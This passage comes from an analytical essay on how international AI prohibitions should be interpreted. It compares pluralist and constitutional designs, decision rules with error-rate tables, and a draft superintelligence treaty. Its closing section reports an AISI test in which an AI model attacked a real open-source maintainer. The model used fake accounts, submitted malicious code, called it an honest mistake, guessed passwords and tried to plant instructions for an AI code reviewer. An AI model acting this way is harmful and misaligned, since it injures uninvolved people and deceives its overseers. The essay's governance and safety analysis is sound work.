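Another defence of overlapping authority draws on the American courts and rests on how well they decide cases. In *The Uses of Jurisdictional Redundancy* (1981), the legal scholar Robert Cover examined a system in which state and federal courts can often hear the same claim. Someone convicted in a state court, for example, can sometimes ask a federal court whether the trial violated the federal Constitution. This duplication looks wasteful to many lawyers. Engineers use "redundancy" more favourably, to mean a spare component that keeps a machine working when another fails, and Barnett's *The Virtues of Redundancy in Legal Thought* later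 urged legal theorists to take that sense seriously.

Cover thought overlap made it more likely that somebody would correct an error. It also gave judges and litigants more room to try new legal ideas, according to Berman (2022), in *Ruth Bader Ginsburg and a Jurisprudence of Legal Pluralism*. Judges who have to remember that other courts may decide the same question may also gradually take a more modest view of their own power. Cover admitted that seeking "a messy and indeterminate end to conflicts" could seem perverse when one court could simply end them, but he thought a legal system should let social conflicts show in the structure of its courts. In a later essay he called rulings "jurispathic" when they kill off every rival interpretation.

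Cover's article is subtitled "Interest, Ideology, and Innovation". Jay Tidmarsh, a legal scholar writing on the review site Jotwell in 2023, explains that the judges of a single system may protect their own interests, fall under one ideology, or resist new ideas. The same three dangers apply to interpreters of an AI prohibition. Officials of a treaty body may gain importance by finding breaches, and a regulator may want to keep laboratories in the country. The specialist bias that worried Guillaume could lead everyone in one field to hold the same theory of which systems are dangerous. An interpreter from outside the field is more likely to notice what they have missed.

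Tidmarsh had accepted the value of redundancy "on faith" until an article by Helen Hershkoff and Luke Norris gave him doubts. They trace how American companies have used overlapping courts to escape accountability since the late nineteenth century. Companies moved cases to federal courts when those were friendlier, and sent consumers and employees to private arbitration when that suited them better. A second court protects whoever can reach it, and companies usually have more money and better lawyers to get them there. Tidmarsh notes that their link between this practice and a wider decline of American democracy is more theory than proof, but their evidence of forum shopping does not depend on it.

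Cover's courts also work under a single constitution, and the Supreme Court can overrule them on questions of federal law. His argument therefore supports having many interpreters below a final one at least as clearly as it supports having no final interpreter. Lahav, one of Cover's later followers, repeats the benefits in *Recovering the Social Value of Jurisdictional Redundancy* but would let the degree of centralisation vary from case to case. She would have judges consider factors including the extent of the underlying disagreement and the drawbacks of inconsistency. Under her test, the right degree of centralisation could differ between fishing quotas and engineered pandemics.

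### Divided loyalties

Krisch considers adaptation, contestation and checks and balances "ultimately insufficient" as a foundation for pluralism. Each is a benefit, but people reasonably disagree about how much certainty to give up for adaptability, and he does not think a theorist should decide that for them. Checks and balances also leave open who may check whom. In Europe, the member states and the Union are the obvious candidates because both have strong claims. Globally, dozens of bodies claim authority, and some with few members issue rules that affect everybody.

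Krisch therefore bases his main argument on public autonomy, the idea that citizens should together make the rules they live under. If people have that right, they should also have some say over whom they share it with. A Dane might want to decide some questions with other Danes, some with other Europeans and some with the whole world. No vote can settle from scratch which group decides which questions, because somebody would first have to decide who could vote. Democratic theorists face a similar problem with free speech, because a democracy needs free speech before it can hold a fair debate about what free speech includes. Krisch starts instead with the communities that people already support in practice, and asks whether that support is compatible with everyone else's equal right to self-government.

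Krisch finds that loyalties are mixed in practice. He cites an estimate by the political scientists Peter Katzenstein and Jeffrey Checkel that 10 to 15 per cent of people in the EU were committed Europeans and 40 to 50 per cent were committed nationalists. The remaining 35 to 40 per cent identified mainly with their own country but also felt partly European. In a 2007 poll in sixteen countries, between 26 and 78 per cent of respondents, depending on the country, agreed that their country should be more willing to make decisions within the UN, even if it sometimes had to go along with a policy that was not its first choice. Supporters were the largest group in ten countries. Krisch argues that if people divide their loyalties this way, an order that gives all final authority to one level misrepresents them. A global constitution would require more loyalty to the world than most people feel,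 and a return to national sovereignty would disregard the outsiders whom national decisions affect.

The step from mixed loyalties to pluralism is open to challenge. Respondents who said that their country should sometimes go along with the UN were accepting that others might overrule their country, which a final interpreter would also require. The polls that Krisch uses date from 1999 to 2009, and none asked who should interpret a treaty. He warns against reading too much into them, and concedes that his argument is not "entirely conclusive", because existing practices involve too little deliberation and leave too many people out. He also thinks that how much respect an institution deserves depends partly on how it treats the outsiders its decisions affect.

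This argument gives a different reason for keeping both bodies in the case of the copying agent. Citizens of the country where the test takes place have a claim to judge its benefits and dangers through their own regulator. Held's principle gives people elsewhere a claim too. On Krisch's view, giving either body the last word would dismiss a claim that has real support.

He also replies to the complaint that people cannot plan under a law with several official meanings. He points out that even in a country with a supreme court, lawyers can rarely predict how it will decide a contested question of principle. Much of people's certainty about the law comes from the settled habits of institutions, and such habits can develop between bodies that have no common superior. This is a fair answer for customs officials or trade regulators, who deal with similar cases every week, but it is weaker for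 replication tests, because a company may need to know the rule before any habit has formed.

Krisch claims only that pluralism may be the least problematic arrangement available for maintaining stability and controlling powerful states, not that it is safe.

### The pluralist case for AI prohibitions

A pluralist can build a strong argument from the work of Krisch and Cover, although neither was writing about AI. The argument starts from the fact that nobody yet knows which AI behaviours are dangerous, and the easiest one to define may not be among them. For example, a treaty that forbids an agent to copy itself might not cover an agent that persuades people to copy it. Governments broadly agree that they want to avoid a catastrophe but do not know which rules would prevent one, and Sabel and Zeitlin designed their method for this kind of uncertainty.

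An early final ruling is risky because the technology changes so quickly. Suppose a treaty court decides in its first year that starting more instances of a model is not replication, because the weights never leave their machine. The ruling works for that year's products, which run a dozen instances for an hour. Two years later, agents run thousands of instances for weeks and divide the work in ways no engineer tracks. By then, companies have built their businesses on the ruling, and the governments that host them resist any change. Every member state has followed the same mistaken ruling, so no country has records of what a stricter rule would have prevented.

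If the interpreters had been free to differ, a cautious regulator might have required a licence for large groups of instances from the beginning, and the others could now learn from its records what they had missed. Mistakes can also go unnoticed when a ruling is too strict. If a final court bans replication tests everywhere, nobody can discover that the tests were detecting dangerous models.

Pluralists can also accept much of the constitutionalist argument about deterrence and trust between rivals. Those benefits come from a shared reading, and interpreters can reach one by persuading each other. Stith (2014), in *Securing the Rule of Law Through Interpretive Pluralism*, argues that having several interpreters encourages reasoned dialogue about what the law means. A treaty body that could not overrule the regulator would have to explain why permission for a test did not cover everything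 the agent did. The regulator might accept the explanation or find a flaw in it.

Another risk is capture, in which an interpreter comes to serve the interests it should restrain. A government might pay most of a treaty court's budget, or former employees of one company might fill its technical staff. Stith argues that the rule of law requires that no single tribunal be able to subordinate a whole legal system to its politics. If a court were captured, scientists and journalists could only criticise it, while a regulator that had kept its own authority could inspect a laboratory or refuse a licence. Pluralists therefore want other institutions to have such authority before anyone knows whether it will be needed.

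This argument depends on conditions that AI prohibitions may not meet. To learn from different readings, people must be able to notice a wrong one, survive its effects and correct it. One regulator's mistake must stay contained long enough for others to learn from it, and companies must publish their test results, including embarrassing ones. The interpreters must also be willing to change their minds.

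The safeguards against error and capture work only if the interpreters are independent of one another. Two bodies that rely on the same company's logs, recruit from the same laboratories or answer to the same government may make the same mistake. How much a second body helps, if at all, also depends on the decision rule, because an objection does not protect anyone if a disputed test goes ahead while the two bodies argue.

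The argument from divided loyalties requires that the people who bear the danger have their own interpreter, or at least a voice in one. Many of them live in countries that have no leading AI company and no regulator able to examine a frontier model. Having several interpreters doesn't meet this requirement if all of them are the companies' own auditors or regulators in the countries where the companies are based, because none of them answers to those people.

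## Positions between the two

A ban on biased hiring systems may meet those conditions while a ban on self-replicating agents fails them, so one arrangement may not suit both. In *A Transnational Take on Krisch's Pluralist Postnational Law*, the legal scholar Gregory Shaffer (2012) agrees with much of Krisch's case against a world constitution, but complains that it is "pluralism all the way through". Shaffer treats hierarchy as a matter of degree, and thinks international institutions and common rules should play a larger part on genocide, trafficking in nuclear weapons and the climate than on other subjects.

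Shaffer's main reason comes from the economics of public goods. A stable climate benefits every state, including those that do nothing for it, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. None will do much without assurance that the rest will too. He thinks only a central institution may be able to give that assurance, especially when time is short.

A red line against runaway AI fits another type of public good even better, the type that depends on the "weakest link". *What's in a Concept?*, an article on international law and global public goods, distinguishes these goods from those that depend on everyone's combined effort, such as a stable climate. If one regulator permits a test and the agent escapes, the other regulators' caution can't prevent the harm. According to *From Contract to Status*, a comment on Krisch's work, Krisch later used these distinctions to work out when institutions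 may act without every state's consent. But a weakest-link problem calls for a minimum standard that no interpreter may go below. Either a final interpreter or a rule that the strictest of several readings wins could set that standard.

Shaffer also doubts that a formal hierarchy works as one in practice. Britain had held a man in Iraq for more than three years without charge, relying on a UN Security Council resolution, and in 2011 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on his case. Without challenging the Council's authority, the court presumed that the Council had not meant to require a breach of human rights, and read the resolution accordingly. A national regulator could do the same with a treaty court's ruling on replication, accepting it as binding but then finding that it did not cover closed networks.

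Daniel Halberstam, in *LJIL Symposium Vol 25-2*, objects that Krisch's case looks strong only when compared with a "wooden" constitutionalism, in which one legal framework ranks every institution. Halberstam calls his own view constitutional, although it has no single arbiter. He thinks several legal systems can each claim the last word and still have constitutional links, if each system's constitution commits it to recognising the others and its officials argue in terms the others understand. The EU and the UN have such links when they disagree about sanctions, but the United States and Egypt do not when American competition law reaches into Egypt. Halberstam thinks Krisch's theory provides no way to distinguish the two situations.

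On this view, the regulator in the case of the copying agent would have to give the treaty body a reasoned answer based on the treaty, and could not dismiss the objection on the ground that the laboratory employs many people. But even if both bodies argued as Halberstam describes, they could still disagree when the company wants to start the test, and Halberstam leaves open which of them the company must obey.

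Neil MacCormick worried about conflicts of this kind. He developed his early, systemic theory of the EU in the early 1990s, after Germany's constitutional court had ruled on the Maastricht Treaty. The theory held that the legal order's stability came from something other than law. In *From Constitutional Pluralism to a Pluralistic Constitution?*, Menéndez (2011) writes that MacCormick moved to a moderate pluralism, under international law, in the second half of that decade. In *Who is afraid of radical pluralism?*, Krisch (2011) attributes the move mainly to concern about political stability. He thinks this concern is exaggerated, because a common framework can inflame a conflict by forcing people to settle the question that divides them most, while an open one lets them work around it.

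Later events partly support MacCormick's worry. *Is Constitutional Pluralism Illiberal?* describes how some member states now use constitutional pluralism to challenge the EU's authority and rules. The EU has survived this, but governments that want less mutual restraint can also invoke a theory that relies on it.

MacCormick's later position would stop the regulator from invoking its national constitution against an AI treaty. International law already bars a state from citing its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. That rule determines which law prevails when the two conflict, but not what "authorisation" means, so a treaty would still need a decision rule.

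### One interpreter for a narrow core

Shaffer's view leads most directly to a treaty that gives one interpreter final authority over a short list of prohibitions on catastrophic harms and leaves everything else to national courts and regulators. The list would include self-replication but not biased hiring. The regulator would have to send the question about the copying agent to the treaty's interpreter and follow the answer. It could still disagree with its foreign counterparts about hiring, where a court can correct most mistakes.

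But someone has to decide what belongs to the core. Suppose the company argues that its agent was not replicating, only starting a parallel instance of itself to finish the job, as many products do. If the core's interpreter rules on that argument, it can expand its own authority case by case, but if the regulator does, any regulator can take a case out of the core by describing it differently.

A defender can reply that the member states should draw the boundary themselves, as a closed list with triggers that inspectors can check. One trigger might be that a model's weights reach a machine the developer had not named in advance. Inspectors could apply this trigger without defining "replication". If the company's test plan named both machines, its first test stayed outside the core and the regulator's permission stands. If it named only one, the case goes to the core's interpreter.

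A closed list will miss acts its drafters did not foresee. For example, an agent that trains a smaller model nearly as capable as itself moves no weights, so its act would fall outside the core until the states amended the list. The states could let the core's interpreter add an item that would lapse after six months unless they confirmed it. This would give the interpreter some power to expand its own jurisdiction, but only temporarily without the states' approval.

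### The strictest reading governs

A treaty could instead let any recognised interpreter forbid an activity. The treaty body's objection would then stop the copying test, whatever the regulator thought. The company would gain nothing by shopping for a permissive regulator, because it would need every interpreter's consent. The boundary of a core would also matter less, since if one body misclassified a case, another could still object.

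Trade sometimes produces this rule without a treaty. Shaffer recalls that when the United States and the EU disagreed over genetically modified food, Argentina, whose farmers already grew modified soya, banned the planting of any modified seed that the EU had not yet approved. It feared that traces of unapproved crops in a shipment would shut its exports out of Europe. The EU's stricter reading of the risk therefore governed Argentine fields, although the EU had no authority over them. An AI company that sells worldwide may follow the strictest regulator for similar reasons. The market gives much less protection in laboratory testing, where the company has no customers to lose.

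*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would form an international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, member states would have to pause its development. The proposal does not specify whether one institute's finding would be enough. Foreign institutes might also struggle to reach their own findings, because the most searching tests need access to a model's inner workings, and an institute may get that access only for models developed in its own jurisdiction. Any objection from a foreign institute would then rest on tests run by the institute in the country where the model was developed.

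Rivals could abuse a power to forbid tests. A government whose companies are behind might object to every test the leading companies propose and give caution as its reason. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so a few well-timed objections could use up most of it. Even if everyone acted in good faith, the rule would also stop some harmless tests, and how many would depend on how often the interpreters make mistakes.

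The best protection against abuse is to make each objection bind the objector too. If China's institute reads "authorisation" to require a human signature for every copy, Chinese laboratories must also collect those signatures. A government would then be less likely to adopt a reading only to slow a competitor. This works for disagreements about meaning, because a reading of the text applies to everyone, but it works badly for objections about evidence, such as a claim that one particular network leaks. It also does not restrain a state that has no advanced laboratories. The treaty could let a large majority of interpreters override a lone objection, but the majority would then make the final decision.

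### A stop with a time limit

Under another arrangement, neither reading prevails immediately. When the treaty body objects, the company suspends the copying test, and the two bodies have, say, sixty days to resolve their disagreement. In the first weeks, they exchange written reasons and inspect the machines. They might agree that the company can repeat the test with the old model, which has already copied itself harmlessly, but not yet with the stronger one.

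The outcome then depends on what happens if the two bodies still disagree after sixty days. If the test may resume, the regulator can prevail by stalling. If the stop continues, the treaty body can, and the strictest reading governs after all. If the case goes to a third body for a binding answer, the treaty has a final interpreter for the hardest cases. A time limit postpones the choice of a decision rule, though the delay is useful if the two bodies can learn something during it.

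People usually fear that a temporary stop will become permanent. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 for twenty-five years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Most of them were glad to, but the example shows that an expiry date guarantees little. Finke studied how an agreement to limit AI development might end and found that some people may work to keep a restriction in place after the danger has passed. If the restriction lasts until AI incidents stop, they could even cause an incident to prolong it. In the eight cases Finke surveyed, ranging from arms control to the climate, no treaty included conditions for ending it once it had achieved its purpose.

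Finke proposes that a limit on AI development should end after five years. During that time, a new organisation would draft the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A similar rule for a single test would make a stop harder to renew each time. For example, the treaty body might need the support of half the other interpreters to renew it after sixty days and two-thirds after six months, and have to bring new evidence each time.

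This reply protects companies better than it protects the public. Finke rates a fixed time limit high for clarity and low for accuracy, since the date arrives whether or not anyone has dealt with the risk. Developers who expect a limit to lapse can also use the wait to prepare to move quickly afterwards. A deadline makes sense if the bodies disagree about whether the network is sealed, because inspectors can find out in sixty days, but somebody will still have to decide whether permission for a test covers every copy the agent makes, and the bodies will know no more about that at the deadline.

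### A draft treaty that mixes the designs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) uses parts of all three designs. This draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, would forbid the development of superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the coalition of member states.

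Nobody can tell before training whether a model will meet that definition, so the draft limits the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no approval. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they must report their code and data beforehand and train under supervision. The draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, though the technical body may make exceptions for work such as safety evaluations. A lower limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that already exist when the treaty begins.

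Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10²² FLOP in roughly a week. The same chips would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. The upper limit is still strict, because companies had already built models that exceeded it by 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

Scher and colleagues observe that numerical limits prevent disputes over the meaning of words. They cite a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. But unlike the energy in a kiloton, the ability that a given amount of computing can produce increases as training methods improve. They use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, two years after states signed an AI agreement, a training run of 10²⁴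 FLOP could produce a model that would have taken 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the time of signing.

Some body therefore has to keep revising the compute threshold, which gives it much of the power that an interpreter of a verbal rule would have had. Specialists also disagree on where regulation should begin. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would start it at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

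Research is harder to count, so Article VIII relies on an interpreter. A Research Controls division within the coalition's technical body decides which restricted research is controlled and which is prohibited. It answers questions from researchers and governments, and it can change the categories as the field changes. This arrangement resembles the narrow core with one interpreter, and it lets people get an answer before they act, which deterrence requires.

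The division does not have final authority, however, because Article III lets each member of an executive council veto the technical body's decisions. The council's only initial members are the United States and China. In an emergency, the technical body's director-general can change a threshold or a research category immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

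These vetoes have opposite effects in different parts of the draft. A training run between the two thresholds needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so either country can stop it and the stricter reading applies. But if the division wants to prohibit a newly dangerous line of research, either country can block the change, and the more permissive reading stays in force. The technical body can also pause a training run that shows worrying behaviour, with no time limit, until it considers the run safe.

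The draft has one main interpreter of its research rules but many collectors of evidence. Under Article X, member states use their own satellites and intelligence services, and the technical body must pass everything it learns to the American and Chinese governments unfiltered. Whistleblowers can report to the coalition or to any member state. This division makes sense because extra observers help settle disputes about fact, such as whether a hidden data centre exists, but adding interpreters would not make the meaning of "prohibited research" any clearer.

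The draft would treat the copying agent quite differently from the treaties imagined so far. It mainly restricts training new models and allows people to run existing ones, so the company could probably repeat its test with the old model. Building a much stronger model would take more training, which might reach the ceiling before anyone asked what "authorisation" meant. The draft avoids the original dispute by prohibiting far more than unauthorised copying, but it depends on existing models being safe to run. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that such models could do much by themselves to advance the creation of superintelligence. However, the incidents of July 2026 showed that an agent can escape from a test without doing that.

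When one member state complains of a possible breach by another, Article XI gives the accused state 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The complaining state can then ask the executive council to adjudicate. If the council finds a breach, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. The article sets no deadline for the council's decision. Since the council acts by consensus, a disagreement between its two members would presumably leave the complaint unresolved.

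Article XII allows any member state to take "Protective Actions" without waiting if there is "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to. These actions range from cyberattacks and the seizure of chips to military strikes on data centres. Under the draft, they are a last resort and must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, states must first try sanctions or other peaceful measures. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews each action afterwards.

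The council decides disputes, but a state may first act on its own reading of the evidence and the rules. Article II makes this easier by presuming that any unauthorised development beyond the training limits aims at superintelligence. Suppose one government counts a training run at 8 × 10²³ FLOP, and another counts it at 1.2 × 10²⁴ because it includes an earlier run whose results the developers reused. The second government could treat the run as an attempt to build superintelligence and bomb the data centre before the council had ruled on how to count. Scher and colleagues hope that their short deadlines will persuade states to wait, but concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. If the council later chose the lower count, it could punish the attacker, but only after the bombing had killed people.

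## Whether several interpreters catch each other's mistakes

Under that draft treaty's vetoes, Chinese officials who noticed a danger that their American counterparts had missed could halt a training run but could not ban the line of research on their own. Whether catching another interpreter's mistake prevents harm therefore depends on what the body that catches it can do under the decision rule.

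Suppose *n* interpreters each rule on a test that the prohibition was meant to stop, and each has a probability *p* of wrongly permitting it, independently of the others. Under a one-permission rule, the test goes ahead if any interpreter approves it. The probability that all of them refuse is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability of a wrongful permission is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Under a one-objection rule, any interpreter can block the test, so it goes ahead only if all of them err, which has a probability of *p*ⁿ.

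If five interpreters each wrongly permit a prohibited action one time in ten, and their errors are independent, the chance of a wrongful permission depends on how their decisions are combined. It is 41 per cent if one permission is enough to allow the action, and 0.001 per cent if one objection is enough to block it. Under majority rule, at least three of the five must err on the same action, and the chance of that is about 0.9 per cent. With a single interpreter, the chance is 10 per cent, so adding four more can make a wrongful permission about four times as likely or reduce its chance by a factor of ten thousand.

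The figures for wrongful prohibition are the same with the rules reversed. If the test is harmless and each interpreter has a one-in-ten chance of forbidding it, the one-objection rule blocks it 41 per cent of the time and the one-permission rule almost never does. A treaty could also set an intermediate rule, such as requiring two objections to block a test.

| Decision rule | Wrongful permission | Wrongful prohibition |
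|---|---|---|
| One of five may permit | 41% | 0.001% |
| Majority of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Two of five may forbid | 0.05% | 8% |
| One of five may forbid | 0.001% | 41% |
| Single interpreter | 10% | 10% |

A majority vote is probably a sensible compromise for most prohibitions. Switching from a majority vote to the one-objection rule lowers the rate of wrongful permissions by slightly less than one percentage point and raises the rate of wrongful prohibitions by about 40 points. If dangerous and harmless tests are equally common, the switch is worthwhile only when a wrongful permission does more than about 47 times as much damage as a wrongful prohibition. If nine tests in ten are harmless, the threshold rises to about 420. A court that wrongly allows a biased hiring system for a year hardly does 420 times as much damage as one that wrongly bans a fair system. But an engineered pandemic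 would do vastly more damage than a few months' delay to a laboratory test. The strictest-reading design therefore makes sense for a short list of catastrophic harms, provided the interpreters err independently.

### How one permission comes to be enough

Forum shopping can let any one regulator approve a dangerous test on behalf of the whole world, even though no text adopts that rule and few governments would sign a treaty that did. Each refusal of the copying test binds the company only in the country that issued it, while a single approval gives the company somewhere to put its machines. An escaped agent could reach the other four countries too, so all five run the 41 per cent risk.

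The real risk could be higher, because companies don't choose regulators at random. One lax regulator that wrongly approves half of the dangerous tests it sees raises the figure to at least 50 per cent, however careful the other four are. The cost of moving machines could lower the risk, since a company that can afford to ask only two of the five has a 19 per cent chance of a wrongful permission. A treaty could also require every regulator to ask about earlier refusals and honour them, so that a company refused once couldn't get permission elsewhere.

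Some forum shoppers want stricter rules, as Australia and New Zealand did in the tuna case. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, describe activists frustrated with slow UN talks on autonomous weapons who threatened to move the subject to another forum, as happened with landmines. But they also find that success depends on power, and that the United States led most of the successful moves. A stricter treaty negotiated elsewhere also binds only the states that join it, whereas a company seeking looser rules needs only one permissive state.

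The one-permission rule is dangerous even if nobody looks for a lenient answer. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, consider several agents who want only the common good and could each undertake an initiative that affects all the others. If each acts on its own judgement, the initiative goes ahead more often than it should. The agent most likely to act is the one with the highest estimate of the benefits, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from a similar problem in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

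For example, suppose a replication test would do net harm of 1 on some scale. Five honest regulators each estimate its value, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each regulator has a 16 per cent chance of thinking the test worthwhile, but there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one of them will. A regulator that followed the "principle of conformity", the remedy in the paper's subtitle, would treat the other four regulators' refusals as evidence that it had misjudged the test.

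Critics can correctly reply that unilateral vetoes have the same defect. Suppose the test would do net good of 1, because it would expose a dangerous model before release. If any one regulator can block it, the most pessimistic estimate determines the outcome, and the chance that somebody blocks it is again 58 per cent. The curse is therefore a reason not to let the most extreme of several estimates determine the outcome, whether that estimate is optimistic or pessimistic, and it is not an argument for prohibition in general.

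The argument for vetoes must rest on the fact that people can usually lift a mistaken ban but cannot repair an irreversible harm. Even this difference disappears if a veto blocks the only test that would have shown that a model copies itself, and the company releases the model without knowing.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay critical of the argument, stresses that the argument's own originators concede that the historical record does not support their principle. This is a serious point about most subjects, because a society can tolerate many bad ideas from dissenters for the sake of the few good ones when the harm from each is limited and reparable. The historical record is weaker evidence about global, irreversible harm, because a unilateral decision that killed everyone would have left nobody to record it.

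### When all the interpreters make the same mistake

The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for duplication in government in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). Administrative reformers at the time treated overlapping agencies as waste. Landau answered with a result from engineering. If a system works as long as one of its parts works, each spare part adds to the cost but cuts the chance of total failure to a fraction of what it was. Landau saw the same principle in the American Constitution's two legislative chambers and separated powers. Cover later defended overlapping courts in the same tradition.

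Multiplying the interpreters' error rates is valid only if they err independently. Suppose that in 30 per cent of cases all five rely on the same evidence, such as one company's logs, and so are right or wrong together. If that evidence misleads them one time in ten, then under the one-objection rule they give a wrongful permission in 0.3 × 0.1, or 3 per cent, of all cases. The other 70 per cent of cases add almost nothing, so the total is about 3,000 times the figure for independent interpreters.

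More interpreters would hardly improve this. If the amount of shared evidence stays the same, two interpreters let through 3.7 per cent of dangerous tests, and five or fifty let through 3.0 per cent. The risk would fall by half if the states instead reduced the share of cases with common evidence from 30 to 15 per cent. A second interpreter is well worth having, but the states should then pay for a second source of evidence before a third interpreter.

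Shared error also changes the comparison between voting rules. If the treaty required two objections instead of one to prohibit a test, wrongful permissions would rise only from 3.00 to 3.03 per cent, while wrongful prohibitions would fall from 32 to 9 per cent. For a pandemic, even three extra wrongful permissions in 10,000 dangerous tests might be too many. But most wrongful permissions would come from errors in the shared evidence, which a stricter voting rule cannot prevent.

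Interpreters can share a mistaken reading as well as mistaken evidence. If they follow one another's rulings, as Guillaume wanted, or persuade one another, as pluralists expect, one body's error can spread to the rest. When pluralists promise both a shared reading and independent checks, the two promises partly conflict. To keep some of each, every interpreter could write down its ruling before reading the others' and discuss the differences afterwards.

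In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001 might make the sites less safe. One reason is common failure, in which an added part brings in a fault that defeats all the others, as when an extra guard is working with the thieves.

Extra guards may also shirk because each assumes that somebody else is watching, and interpreters could do the same. Suppose a regulator misses one dangerous test in ten when it examines every test carefully, but four in ten once it knows that a treaty body will also check. If the treaty body relaxes in the same way and their mistakes are independent, 16 per cent of dangerous tests will get past both, even though either could block them. A single careful regulator would have missed 10 per cent.

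Sagan called the remaining danger overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because they trust the backup. In January 1986, engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets advised against launching Challenger in unusual cold. Their managers overruled them, arguing in part that if the first rubber seal in a joint failed to seat, the second would, but the cold had stiffened both seals. A company with five approvals for its copying test might likewise try a stronger model, or a less carefully sealed network, than it would with only one approval.

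A single interpreter can also be careless or overconfident, so this doesn't prove that one is better than several. But *p* can rise with the number of interpreters, so a treaty that relies on *p*ⁿ needs some way to keep each one working as if nobody else would check. For instance, inspectors could mix invented test plans with known faults in with the real ones and publish how many each interpreter caught.

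In an argument that resembles Landau's, Cihon and colleagues say that a single global institution for AI could fail all at once, while a decentralised system would fail to the same degree only if all its institutions "simultaneously 'break' or fail to innovate at once". They mean institutional failure, such as losing public confidence or being unable to adapt. They are probably right about that kind of failure, because if one of five regulators collapses, the other four remain.

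The claim does not hold for wrongful permissions. Under the one-permission rule, a decentralised system allows a catastrophe when one part fails, even if all the others work perfectly. Under the one-objection rule, every part has to fail, but common evidence can make that happen in 3 per cent of cases instead of one in 100,000. Cihon and colleagues themselves describe another way for every part to fail, since powerful actors can afford to send representatives to every forum and may capture them all.

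A system of several institutions can fail even when each one does its job correctly. Cihon and colleagues give the example of the Montreal Protocol, which encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons in place of the chemicals it phased out. The replacements turned out to be potent greenhouse gases. The protocol was working well as an ozone treaty, and the climate agreements had no authority over it. States took almost three decades to agree on an amendment. Similarly, a cybersecurity agency and a product-safety regulator could each apply its own part of an AI prohibition correctly, yet neither might have the authority to stop a dangerous test.

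### Two analyses of the same incident

Recent work on AI models gives a rare chance to compare how two bodies read the same event. The *Incident Report* is from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests what advanced models can do. According to the report, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026. Some of the AI agents under test had been acting against real people and organisations.

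AISI gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a simulated company network and retrieve a piece of data. In the worst case, the model failed using the permitted methods, then submitted malicious code to a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, apparently so that a machine in the simulated network would download it. The project's maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise, and the model created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the change. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that an outside developer examined the code and raised the alarm. The model called the problem an "honest mistake" and tried to add malicious code again, but the maintainers never approved it.

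The attack failed under something like a one-objection rule, since the code could not enter the project without approval. But the rule could have failed if a maintainer had judged the change by how many people supported it, because the fake accounts would have made one model count as several supporters.

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the model's behaviour. In AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation. During long tasks, a model's history is too long to keep in full, so the model periodically condenses it into notes. The researchers added up to 16 statements to the notes from just before the malicious submission, indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and then let the model continue.

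Mythos 5 kept attacking in all 25 runs with all 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Yet when the notes contained about four or more of the additions and the researchers stopped the task to ask directly, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise's scope. With fewer additions, it more often gave the wrong answer.

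A copy of the model that only had to answer a question about the case often judged it better than the copy that was trying to finish the task, but it needed accurate notes. Similarly, a treaty body with no stake in a company's test may notice problems that the company's engineers have rationalized away, unless it has only the engineers' own account to read.

Järviniemi and colleagues interpret the behaviour as a form of "motivated reasoning". They identified 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In the most common one, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such a file. Every bad argument they found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated and that the attack could therefore continue.

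Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in 9 of the 43 runs that AISI conducted with Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic found that in six of the eight less serious runs the model had repeatedly guessed a password for the evaluation computer, and in five it had tried to plant instructions that would mislead an AI code reviewer. Anthropic's explanation for the model's persistence differs in emphasis from AISI's. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project*, quotes Anthropic's hypothesis of "momentum", in which the model's notes and earlier actions imply that someone has already approved its course of action.

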